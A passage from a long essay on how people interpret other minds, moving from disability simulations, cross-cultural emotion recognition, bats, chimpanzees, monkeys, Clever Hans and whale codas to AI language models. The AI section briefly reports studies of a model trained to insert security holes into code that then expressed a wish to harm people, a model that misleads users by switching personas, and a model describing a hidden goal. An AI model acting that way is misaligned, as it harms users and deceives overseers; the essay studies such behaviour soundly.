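*Crip For A Day* (Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb, 2017) reports two experiments, with 110 students altogether, that simulated dyslexia, hearing loss and other impairments. Afterwards, the students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless, but also warmer towards disabled people. They reported a better understanding of what disability is like, but their attitudes about interacting with disabled people did not improve. In the second experiment, they expressed more pity and more discomfort about such contact. A participant quoted in *"Sympathy" vs. "Empathy"* said of simulated dyslexia that "with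 time and practice I could learn to live with it", but that the exercise had been too short for this.

Simulations sometimes improve attitudes. *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* (Ma and Mak, 2022) combined 12 studies in which people used wheelchairs, crutches or similar aids. Participants became much more anxious, although this result comes from only two studies and is very imprecise. Their ideas about social inclusion improved slightly, by 0.24 standard deviations, and in three studies with a later follow-up they held fewer stereotypes. These improvements may have occurred because a person who borrows a wheelchair for an hour meets the same steps and narrow doors as someone who uses one every day. They learn something true about the obstacles in a building, even if they get a misleading impression of life with a disability.

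Most of this research measured attitudes rather than accuracy, and people can become kinder without becoming better informed. But it does show that people's feeling that they have understood someone is poor evidence that they have.

### Recognising emotions across cultures

Nearly all the research on how accurately people from different cultures understand each other concerns emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman asked people in Papua New Guinea who had no written language to show how they would look in situations such as the death of their child. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised expressions posed by Americans. This supports Wittgenstein's idea that an explorer can start from shared human behaviour.

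Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, combined the available studies and found that people everywhere recognized emotions better than chance, but were more accurate with members of their own group. *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a page on the website How Emotions Are Made, gives average accuracies of just under 80% within a culture and 68% across cultures for photographs of six emotions. Random guessing among six labels would be right about 17% of the time.

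The gap was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other, whether they lived in the same country, lived near each other or often spoke by telephone. Members of majorities were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. This matches the imbalance between blind and sighted people in the imitation games.

Studies of voices have found similar results. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2020) covers 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised many emotions in foreign voices, but they were less accurate when the speaker's culture was more distant from their own.

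More recent evidence makes people's advantage in reading their own group look less dependable. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,500 Dutch and Chinese adults watched short silent videos of people from both countries expressing eight emotions. The researchers had announced in advance that they expected each group to do better with its own, but this did not happen with posed expressions. Dutch participants were more accurate than Chinese participants on both Dutch faces (by about 5 percentage points) and Chinese faces (by about 2). Both groups found the Chinese faces easier to read. Earlier studies of spontaneous expressions had also produced mixed results on whether people read their own group better.

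Recognising an emotion is only a small part of understanding someone. A visitor who sees that a knight is angry still has to find out why, and people who have learned to hide their anger may give the visitor nothing to recognise.

### How far the results reach

In most of the experiments on imagining, asking and sharing a situation, participants shared a culture with the people they judged, and often a university or a home. Applying the results to radically different minds therefore requires extrapolation. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* (2020) comes closer to testing people who differ in this way. Participants in a museum and a laboratory who took the perspective of American Indians felt more empathy but were no less biased. This agrees with the other findings, although it concerns bias rather than accuracy.

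An interpreter needs new information more than a greater effort of imagination, and this probably holds even more strongly for people who live very differently. But the two sources of information that worked best in the experiments may work less well for them. Looking at the same picture helps because people usually react to it in the same way. A fowl dying of poison might have upset a European visitor and relieved a Zande husband who had just got his answer. The visitor would have seen what the husband saw, but his own reaction would have misled him about the husband's.

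Asking requires a shared language and knowing what to ask. The couples worked from a printed list of statements that both partners understood, but Evans-Pritchard first had to find out which questions the Azande could answer. Animals usually can't answer questions, and it is unclear how reliable an AI system's answers are.

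## Interpreting animals

A bat cannot tell us how it felt to catch a moth, and a person who spent a night in its cave would hear almost none of what it hears. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel chose the bat for his essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) because few people doubt that bats, as fellow mammals, have experiences, even though they perceive the world very differently from us.

### What Nagel's argument rules out

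Nagel's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Bats have experiences, so there is something it is like to be a bat.
2. Bats perceive the world largely by sonar, which means calling out and listening for the echoes.
3. To know what an experience is like, a person must have had it or be able to build it up in imagination from experiences they have had.
4. Nothing in human experience is close enough to a bat's sonar to build from.
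5. So human beings cannot know what it is like for a bat to perceive by sonar.

According to the third premise, this kind of knowledge depends on simulation. Salzani (2022) quotes Nagel's reason for this premise in *Looking at Bats*: "our own experience provides the basic material for our imagination". Someone can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and hanging by their feet all day. But this is imagining what it would be like for a person to live that way, and Nagel wanted to know what it is like for a bat.

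The conclusion is only about what a bat's experience is like, not what the bat perceives, wants or will do next. Nagel thought we could tell from bats' bodies and behaviour that they feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger. An experimenter can also hang strings across a dark room and find out how thin a string has to be before bats start flying into it, without knowing how a string sounds to a bat.

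Critics have often taken Nagel to be more pessimistic than he was. The zoologist Donald Griffin, who helped to discover bat sonar, accused him of "paralytic perfectionism", by which he meant that Nagel discouraged research by demanding complete knowledge. In 2024 Nagel protested that Carolyn Ristau, the author of a book about Griffin, had seriously misrepresented his view, because he had never thought that a bat's experience was completely beyond our knowledge. His 1974 essay had proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe at least part of an experience to those who cannot have it. He regards later discoveries about bats as the kind of result he had in mind.

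The fourth premise is open to question, because some blind people find their way by clicking with their mouths and listening for echoes. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* (2026) reports that blind experts located echoes more accurately than sighted novices, and did better the more clicks they heard. Nagel suggested in a footnote that someone who knew what such people's experience was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's is like. That would still take a lot of imagination, because a bat closing in on an insect can call more than a hundred times a second, at pitches people cannot hear.

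### Akins's instrument panel

The philosopher Kathleen Akins questioned the first premise. In *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), she asked what biologists' findings on bat sonar suggest about a bat's experience. Richard Dawkins had proposed that bats use echoes to build a model of the space around them, much as we use light. Akins thought bats probably do something simpler.

A hunting bat changes its calls as it searches for an insect, approaches it and catches it. Akins put the range of most bats' sonar at about three metres. Many cells in the part of a bat's brain that processes sound respond to one aspect of an echo, such as the target's distance, and do not respond to features that don't matter to the chase. Just before the catch, the bat has very precise information about distance but probably little else.

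Akins compared these groups of cells to dials on an instrument panel. She imagined a tiny pilot, the "wingflapper", who reads the dials and steers the bat, and argued that a fairly simple control system could do the pilot's job. For example, an echo from something large could set off a sharp upward turn without the bat representing a tree. She cautiously concluded that bats may not experience a world of objects and so may not have a point of view at all, in which case Nagel's interpreter would not be missing anything.

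*Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* presents several findings that count against this picture. If a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues its final calls or returns to those of the approach instead of restarting the hunt, as though it still had that moth in mind. Bats can also learn to choose prey by how fast it beats its wings, and they use their eyes more than Akins allowed. Specialised cells don't rule out the perception of objects either, since people see objects such as trees even though many cells in the human visual system respond only to edges or simple shapes.

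More recent evidence comes from homing bats. For *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats*, Goldshtein, Chen and colleagues moved wild Kuhl's pipistrelles, which weigh about six grams, to various points within their home range. The team tracked 76 bats over distances of up to three kilometres from where they were caught, according to the Max Planck Society's *Echolocating bats use an acoustic cognitive map for navigation* (2024). Of those that had to rely on echolocation alone, 95% were back at their roosts within minutes. They wandered at first, then turned and flew directly home, apparently because they had worked out where they were.

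An animal can find its way without a map. *Animal navigation without mental representation* describes how it may head for something it can see, repeat a remembered series of turns, or keep track of how far and in which direction it has travelled. The last method cannot explain how a bat gets home after someone has carried it somewhere else. *Thinking of Oneself as Someone* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers released bats in a crater outside their home range. Once out of the crater, the bats used distant hills and the lights of settlements to work out a direct route home that they could not have learned before.

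It is therefore hard to believe that bats have no representation of places, although this does not show that they are conscious of them. Akins's argument also has another gap, because simple control does not rule out experience. For example, sneezing is a reflex, but people still feel it.

These objections don't defeat the argument in another of Akins's papers, *A bat without qualities?* (1993), that nobody can tell ahead of time what science will reveal about an alien point of view. Until we know much more about the structure of a bat's experience, we are in a poor position to say that a scientific description of that structure would leave out the experience's "tone or shading".

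### Hebb and the Yerkes chimpanzees

Chimpanzees are easier to interpret because their fear and anger look familiar. *Emotion In Man And Animal* (Hebb, 1946) reports that researchers at the Yerkes Laboratories in the United States tried for two years to describe the temperaments of their adult chimpanzees without using words for human emotions or attitudes. They ended up with an "almost endless series of specific acts" in which they could find no order. When staff used such words freely, they could quickly describe what each animal was like, and a newcomer who had heard these descriptions could handle the chimpanzees much more safely.

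Hebb, a Canadian psychologist, wanted to know what the words referred to. He found that staff called a chimpanzee afraid if it avoided a particular thing, nervous if it startled more easily than usual, and shy if it avoided strangers but not people it knew. Someone who sees a chimpanzee back away from a visitor cannot tell whether it is shy without knowing how it behaves with its keepers. A list of the chimpanzee's acts may contain that information, but a reader could not tell from the list which entries to compare.

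Two females, Bimba and Pati, both attacked people. The staff agreed that Bimba was friendly but quick-tempered and that Pati hated people. They remembered Bimba lashing out openly after some apparent threat and Pati attacking by stealth. But when they kept a record, they found that Bimba made more unprovoked attacks than Pati, perhaps because people went near her more often. Bimba also quite often lured people within reach by seeming friendly. The real difference was that, the rest of the time, Bimba usually sought people's company and Pati rarely did.

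The staff did not explain everything in this way. A trusted male chimpanzee called Frank once spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's arm, apparently in a friendly way, and then bit it viciously. The staff discussed this repeatedly but never agreed on what he had felt. They thought another chimpanzee, Kambi, was beyond explanation. If they had been reading human feelings into whatever they saw, they would probably have had an explanation for both.

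Newcomers to the laboratory had not spent years observing the chimpanzees, but they benefited from a few words that they had learned among human beings. Nobody needed to imagine being the chimpanzee Bimba. The staff may seem to have succeeded through immersion, since people at the laboratory had observed nearly all of the 30 chimpanzees daily for between 6 and 19 years. However, long familiarity had also given the staff a false memory of Bimba's attacks, which only the written record corrected.

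Hebb hoped to turn the staff's impressions into criteria that other people could check. He recommended comparing an animal's behaviour with what it does at other times. He also separated behaviour that people can recognise as emotional in itself, such as a temper tantrum, from signs they have to learn, such as scratching or moaning before a tantrum, which can vary between chimpanzees. This is close to Wittgenstein's distinction between criteria and symptoms.

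A chimpanzee called Soda shows how Hebb's approach worked. In an experiment with frightening objects, she would take her food, walk unhurriedly about ten feet away, and watch the infants next door. Hebb concluded that she was afraid rather than bored, because she had clearly avoided the objects in earlier trials, behaved this way only in that experiment, and jumped at small noises while she sat there. Readers who have never met Soda can follow this reasoning and disagree with it.

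Hebb's account therefore supports the value of better criteria more than it supports immersion as a separate way of knowing, although finding those criteria took years of living with the animals. He gave no figures for how many people the chimpanzees injured under either system, so his claim about the newcomers is a report from experienced staff, not a controlled comparison. He also did not claim to know what Bimba's anger felt like. By "emotion" he meant a state of the nervous system that makes certain kinds of behaviour more likely.

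### Imanishi, Kawai and the monkeys of Koshima

In Japan, researchers made familiarity with individual animals their official method. The ecologist Kinji Imanishi began studying wild monkeys with two students in 1948. He wanted fieldworkers to identify each animal and record its interactions with others over long periods (Kyoto University, 2014). His colleague Masao Kawai also recommended *kyokan*, which Varsity's *Need science be objective?* translates roughly as "feel at one with".

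Their most famous discovery came from the small island of Koshima, where they had started to feed the monkeys. In September 1953, a female about eighteen months old, whom they called Imo, began taking sweet potatoes to a brook and washing off the sand. *"Sweet-Potato Washing" Revisited* (Hirata, Watanabe and Kawai, 2001) summarises Kawai's record of how the habit spread. By 1958, 15 of the 19 monkeys aged between two and seven washed their potatoes, but only 2 of the 11 adults did, one of whom was Imo's mother.

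Potato washing first spread between playmates and within families, usually from the young to the old. Males over four years old seldom learned it, probably because they had moved to the edge of the troop and no longer ate with the young. Later, babies picked it up from their mothers. By 1962 only four of the monkeys born after 1951 did not wash their potatoes, and all four had the same mother.

The researchers could not have discovered this pattern without knowing which monkey was which. It is less clear that they needed to feel at one with the monkeys. Someone who didn't care about Imo could have kept the same record, though perhaps not for as many years. Sympathy may have helped more with deciding what to look for. In 1952, before anyone had seen Imo wash a potato, Imanishi published an imaginary debate between an evolutionist, a layman and a monkey about whether animals could have culture.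 He thought they could if they lived in lasting groups and learned from each other. Imagining the monkey's side of the argument gave him a good hypothesis, and suggesting hypotheses is the role that Hempel allowed empathy to play.

The hypothesis still had to be tested against the record, which left some doubt. The psychologist Bennett Galef later argued that potato washing had spread slowly enough for each monkey to have discovered it on its own. The habit ran in families, which counts against this, although relatives also tend to eat in the same places. Kawai was careful not to make the monkeys seem too human. He called the habit "preculture" because monkeys do not teach each other or punish those who do things differently.

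Kawai's explanation of why the monkeys had moved from the brook to the sea was weaker. Some of them dipped the potato again after every bite or two, and he thought they were seasoning it. A person who did that probably would be, but the monkeys may also have moved because the brook dried up when there was little rain. Offering them a bowl of fresh water and a bowl of salt water would have been a better test than imagining himself in their place.

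### Clever Hans

Familiarity with an animal can also mislead people. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten spent several years teaching a horse, Hans. Hans tapped out answers to questions with his hoof, and he seemed able to add, work with fractions, tell the date and read German. Von Osten did not charge admission, and in 1904 a commission of experts found no sign of a trick. Hans often answered correctly even when von Osten was away and a stranger asked the question.

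The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans more systematically. He held up cards with numbers on them, letting the questioner see the number only some of the time. Hans gave the right answer 98% of the time when the questioner knew it, but only 8% of the time when the questioner did not. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinkers, and Hans was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans was evidently getting the answers by watching people.

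Pfungst eventually saw how the horse, Hans, got the answers right. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to look at his hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could make him start and stop by copying these movements, without asking anything. He then took the horse's role in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while people thought of a number. Nearly all of them gave the answer away by moving their heads, and hardly any knew they were doing it.

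Before Pfungst's experiments, Hans seemed to pass some demanding tests. He could answer new questions, and his answers made sense as arithmetic, but someone who knew the answer was always present. More years with von Osten would not have exposed the mistake, because they would have given Hans more practice in reading him. Pfungst exposed it by making sure that the questioner could not give Hans cues.

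Hebb's staff ran less risk of this, since nobody wanted Bimba to bite them. Even so, a keeper who expects an attack may move nervously and provoke one. Owners who teach their dogs to press buttons that play recorded words have more reason to worry. If the owner glances at the button for "walk", the dog may press it in response to the glance.

### Structure in the calls of sperm whales

A computer searching through recordings cannot cue an animal with a glance, and it can handle far more sound than a person could listen to. One of the most ambitious projects is the Cetacean Translation Initiative, or Project CETI, which studies sperm whales. These whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from about 60 whales near the Caribbean island of Dominica. They sorted the codas into 18 rhythms, which depend on the spacing of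 the clicks, and 5 tempos, which depend on how long the coda lasts. The same rhythm can occur at different tempos. Whales also sometimes add an extra click, or gradually lengthen or shorten their codas over a series while another whale matches the change.

In 2025 Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that the clicks differ in the quality of their sound as well as their timing. They found two main patterns, which they compared to the vowels *a* and *i*.

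These features can combine to make far more signals than biologists had recognised. Whales could use them to say many different things, but this is not evidence that they do. A melody also has rhythm, tempo and ornament, and nobody can translate it into English. Someone with a perfect statistical model of codas would be in the same position as Winch's observer, who knew how likely each Chinese word was to follow the others but did not know Chinese.

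### Translating without a dictionary

Computers can sometimes translate between two human languages without having seen the same text in both. In 2023 Shafi Goldwasser, David Gruber, Adam Kalai and Orr Paradise asked in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* when this might work for whales. They imagine a large set of possible translators, each of which never gives two whale messages the same English translation. They assume that a language model can judge how plausible English text is. The right translator should nearly always produce plausible text, while a wrong one should eventually produce nonsense.

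A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose the right translator never produces nonsense, and that every wrong one does so in at least a fraction α of messages. If the messages are independent, a wrong translator will get through *n* of them without being caught with a probability of at most (1 − α)ⁿ. With *N* wrong translators, the expected number still in the running is at most

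N × (1 − α)ⁿ

If there were a million wrong translators and each produced nonsense only 1% of the time, then after 1,850 messages the expected number that had produced no nonsense would be below 0.01. The researchers would very probably be left with only the right translator. More complex languages make the task easier, because they give a wrong translator more opportunities to produce nonsense.

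The calculation depends on two assumptions familiar from Quine and Davidson. The first is that every wrong translator sometimes produces nonsense. A translator that always turned "rabbit" into "undetached rabbit parts", and adjusted everything else to match, might never do so. The second is that the right translation sounds plausible to a language model trained on human writing, which is the principle of charity in statistical form. If whales talk about things no human has written about, the correct translation may look like nonsense, and the method would then reject it. Researchers could first tell the model about the lives of whales, but they would have to learn about those lives in some other way.

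### Sandis's objection

Sandis, in *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, thinks the whole project of translation is misconceived. His argument has three steps.

1. Nobody can translate an animal's signals into a human language unless the animal and human beings share concepts.
2. They can share concepts only if they share behaviour and the practices that go with it.
3. So no device can translate the signals of animals whose practices we do not share.

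He says that a whale that could speak English would not ask us to take our camera away, because that request requires the concepts of a camera and of taking something away. He does think animals have some concepts. A dog that presses a button for "walk" is doing what it used to do by looking at the door, and it can express the desire for a walk without having the concept of desire. He also approves of CHAT, a system divers use to play a particular sound whenever they pass each other a toy, hoping that dolphins will imitate the sound to ask for it. People and dolphins would then share a practice in which the sound has a use.

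Sandis accepts that computers can find patterns linking sounds with behaviour, but denies that this amounts to deciphering what the sounds mean. Playback experiments are a good test of how much such patterns leave out. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of alarm calls to wild vervet monkeys in Kenya when no predator was near. Vervets have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When monkeys on the ground heard the leopard call, they tended to run into the trees. The eagle call made them look up or run for cover, and the snake call made them look down at the ground around them.

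Unlike von Osten, the researchers were not standing in front of the animals with the answer, and there was no leopard nearby, so the monkeys were responding to the call alone. Someone who knows this can use the call correctly and could warn a vervet of a leopard. The experiment does not settle whether the best English translation is "leopard" or "get up a tree", but further playbacks could help, for example to monkeys already in a tree.

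Machine learning can help researchers choose which recordings to play to animals. Michael Pardo and colleagues trained a computer on 469 calls by African elephants and reported in 2024 that it correctly identified which elephant was being addressed in 27.5% of calls, compared with about 8% for a control. They then played recordings to 17 elephants. The elephants approached the loudspeaker sooner, and called back sooner, when the original caller had been addressing them rather than another elephant. In 2025 Laela Sayigh and colleagues described at least 22 whistle types that wild dolphins in Florida share, in addition to the whistles that identify individuals. They have been using playback to test whether one of the shared types is an alarm and another a response to something unexpected.

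These cases suggest that Sandis's second step is ambiguous. Sharing a practice could mean doing something together, as the divers hope to do with dolphins, or it could mean that each species does the same sort of thing among its own kind. People and vervets don't escape from leopards together, but both run from danger and warn their companions. People and elephants both call to particular individuals who are out of sight. If this is enough for a shared concept, some translation is possible without a shared life. But if Sandis requires people and animals to do things together, he has not explained why "leopard" is such a bad translation.

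His argument is much stronger for signals used in activities that have no human counterpart. Sperm whales spend much of their lives hunting squid by sonar in deep, dark water, and some of their codas may mark distinctions that matter only to an animal that lives this way. Playback experiments might still show that whales treat two codas differently, and an interpreter might learn when to expect each one, just as Kuhn's bilingual speaker can learn a word with no equivalent in their first language. The interpreter would then know how whales use the codas but have no English words for them.

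## Interpreting AI systems that talk like people

Interpreting a chatbot is difficult in nearly the opposite way to interpreting a sperm whale. A chatbot writes English, usually well, and most of what it writes is easy to understand. If it writes "I'm sorry, this bug is driving me mad", everybody knows what the words mean, but an interpreter still has to find out whether they reveal anything about the chatbot that they would reveal about a colleague.

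### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, the program receives the beginning of a book, news article, piece of code or online conversation and predicts what comes next. An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers inside the program to make the right continuation a little more probable. Developers call the program that results from a vast number of these adjustments a base model.

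Predicting text well takes more than grammar. A program has to multiply to continue "What is 347 × 28?" correctly. In one story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A base version of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference, which requires keeping track of what he wants and what she doesn't know.

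In post-training, developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the persona that users interact with. They adjust the program further to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless.

Language models sound like people because they learn from human writing, but they do more than repeat it. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, points out that models learning to predict words also acquire internal representations of sentence structure and meaning that nobody programmed. Still, they learn language very differently from people. A child cries from pain for a year or more before learning to say "it hurts", while a base model learns the phrase only from text.

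### Who is talking

Marks and colleagues think people can understand an AI assistant largely as they understand a character in a story. According to their Persona Selection Model, pre-training teaches the program to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. An interpreter can then ask what the Assistant believes and wants, much as a reader asks about Linda and David, without assuming that the program itself believes or wants anything.

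This explains some surprising results. When researchers trained a model to put security holes into code that users had asked for, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The only obvious connection is that somebody who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious. The model does not begin to express this wish if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully.

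The rival view is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the underlying model is itself an agent that plays the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet, and its aims and psychology may be nothing like ours. Someone who understood the Assistant perfectly would still not know when the model was going to drop the role. At the other extreme is the view that the model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own.

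There are also positions in between. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice, who knows what happened and lies. Or it might simulate Alice most of the time but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case both characters are honest, but the user is still misled. An interpreter who studied only the characters would miss the part of the system that switches between them.

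*Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that a model could in principle have stable dispositions that fit no psychological description. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) go further in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggesting that models may use distinctions that people have no concept for.

### What would separate the two views

If the Persona Selection Model is nearly complete, someone who knew the Assistant's character and the limits of the program's abilities should rarely be surprised by what the program does. If there is a shoggoth, the same aims should appear whichever character is speaking, and also in text with no speaker. Some of those aims should be ones that no plausible character would have.

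One way to look for an agent behind the Assistant is to give the model text that is not a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued with several lines of file settings instead of a poem, as a base model might. The response showed no sign of another agent.

In a coin-tossing test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it two tasks, one it tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and says that a coin will decide. The text breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the *user's* words. In one version, heads meant a calculation about dice and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it usually favoured the side that led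 to its preferred task, while the base model gave each side about 50%.

The test shows that post-training changes more than the Assistant's lines, because the Assistant's preferences also affected words outside them. Three explanations fit this result. Defenders of the shoggoth view can say that the model itself has acquired those preferences. Their opponents can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters, or that the model has learned to tell stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers.

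Evidence from inside the models mostly favours the Persona Selection Model. Post-trained models largely reuse representations from pre-training, and one study found that fewer than 1% were new. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used passages that convey an emotion without naming it, and found that researchers could detect the emotion from a base model's internal activity as well as from a post-trained model's. We would expect this if the Assistant is built from the same representations as characters in stories. However, Marks and colleagues warn that familiar representations may simply be easier to find.

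*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model played various roles, such as a pirate or a dragon, and judged which texts each role would claim as its own. Its judgements depended on how surprising a text was for the role compared with how surprising it was for the Assistant. So the Assistant seems to remain a reference point even when another character is speaking. This supports the idea that the Assistant has a special place, but it also fits the view that the Assistant is an actor playing the pirate.

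Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the character. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), characters that differed only in their written descriptions gave much the same core advice and were equally accurate on facts, but differed in what they added and how complete their answers were. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that spent 30 hours on a simulated island. Five of them ran without the file describing their personality, which made no clear difference to the range of things they did.

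These results are weak evidence for a shoggoth, something beneath the persona, because a written description only changes how the Assistant presents itself. Removing it leaves the character that post-training produced. An aim would be better evidence if it persisted through every change of character, nobody had rewarded it in training, and researchers could trace it to a mechanism other than the ones that simulate people.

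Such an aim is possible. Programs have learned to play chess and Go extremely well without seeing any human games, and whatever pursuit of goals they have owes nothing to human characters. If developers rely more on this kind of training, assistants may become less like people. Marks and colleagues did not notice their model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is their impression, and they give no measurements.

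### How well people predict what models will do

An interpreter who simulates a language model has to assume that it gets from question to answer roughly as a person would, which is sometimes a fair assumption. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered 71% of a set of everyday reasoning problems correctly, and gemma-4-31b did about as well. It also had trouble with the same kinds of problem, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87% right, but their answers matched people's less closely, so a model can become less like us as it becomes more capable.

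*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found that models and people make similar kinds of mistakes. But the order of the problems affected people's mistakes more strongly and consistently than it affected the models' mistakes. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models on stories about false beliefs, like the one about Maxi's chocolate, which people almost always get right. Between 16 and 34 of the models answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on how the researchers presented the stories.

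People tend to overestimate how much AI systems resemble them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. People who made a particular choice were also more likely to expect it from the model.

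The study represents both tendencies in one formula:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (model's choice − average human choice)

The number ρ (rho) measures how far people project their own preferences, and r measures how far they allow for the model's difference from people in general. Both lie between 0 and 1, and an accurate predictor would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose people on average put 40 of 100 tokens into a risky investment and the model puts in 70. Someone who would invest 60, with ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, adds half of their own 60, half of the average 40, and a fifth of the 30-token gap between the model and the average. Their prediction is 30 + 20 + 6 = 56, which is 14 tokens from the model's choice and 4 from their own.

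Experience with AI did not make the predictions noticeably better. When other participants predicted people's choices, they projected their own preferences about as strongly but were much more accurate. Projection works for predicting people but not AI because other people usually are like us. It is still reasonable to follow Gordon's advice and start from one's own attitudes, correcting them when something unexpected happens, but predicting a model requires more correction.

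People also have to judge what a model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered another question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, but when people did generalise, they did so in consistent ways. For example, someone who sees a model answer a college physics question correctly may expect it to manage elementary mathematics.

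A student who is good at arithmetic and advanced calculus is very likely to be good at the calculus in between, but a model might not be. A user who had seen it do only the first two would trust it with all three. Vafa and colleagues calculated that, where mistakes have serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 can do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to ask them, because a few good answers make people overconfident. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they were not.

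People are somewhat better at predicting a chatbot's character. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people read a chatbot's setup instructions and predicted its traits. Their predictions correlated with its measured traits, but they overestimated its good traits and underestimated how much it would flatter users. Several of these experiments used models that are now old, so the particular errors may have changed. People's habit of projecting their own choices is likely to last longer, since it does not depend on what the model does.

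### Signs that copying can produce

Inference from criteria faces what the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the gaming problem, which they raised about sentience, the capacity to feel. A dog that limps and guards its paw did not learn these signs of pain from human descriptions, but a language model has learned from enormous amounts of writing by and about people in pain. It can therefore produce the verbal signs of pain whether or not it feels anything, even if nobody intends to deceive us.

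Bayes' theorem shows how much weaker a sign can become as evidence in this way. Suppose a colleague complains of frustration 60% of the time when frustrated and 2% of the time otherwise. If we initially put the chance that the colleague is frustrated at 20%, a complaint raises it to about 88%. Now suppose that a model, because it imitates people who are struggling with code, would write the same complaint 60% of the time if it had a state like frustration and 50% of the time if it didn't. The complaint would then raise the chance that it had such a state from 20% to only about 23%.

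AI systems clearly copy human writing in some cases. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to describe a plan to make paperclips. Such a plan is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and the model's training is unlikely to have encouraged it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why people crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues themselves think that if developers didn't shape emotional expression in post-training, it would probably just mimic what was common in the training text.

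One reply is to look for signs of emotion that come with changes in behavior. While playing Pokémon, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. That is more than imitating the word "panic", but frightened people in stories also make bad decisions, so a model that has learned to write like them may also have learned to make bad decisions like theirs.

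Experimenters could instead try to prevent copying, as Pfungst did when he put blinkers on Clever Hans. They could train a model on text that never mentioned a certain sign and check whether the sign appeared anyway. This might work for something rare, but frustration appears in nearly everything people write. Researchers already rewrite well-known psychological tests so that a model cannot have memorised them. Van Dijk thinks this is only a beginning, because a person who can no longer speak can still show thought by composing music or solving a logic puzzle, whereas a language model has to take every test in language.

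Another reply is to look at the mechanism. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, considers AI agents that imitate human behaviour so well that everybody treats them as conscious. He denies that there could be a further fact about them that no evidence would ever reveal. But he accepts that people might change their minds when they learned how the agents worked, as someone who hears a scream stops worrying on finding that it was a recording. If the agents worked in a way equivalent to a human brain, there would no longer be a difference between acting conscious and being conscious.

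Van Dijk replies more practically that we attribute beliefs and intentions to other people because this helps us predict what they will do, and that we could do the same with models when it is useful. Copying matters much less on this view. If a model usually tries something drastic after writing "I'm stuck", its user has good reason to take the remark seriously, wherever it came from.

The gaming problem is therefore most serious for inferences about feeling. It is less serious for predictions of what the Assistant will do next, because we can check those against what it does. The lines an actor speaks as Hamlet are good evidence that Hamlet is grieving, but hardly any evidence that the actor is.

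### Meeting in a shared world

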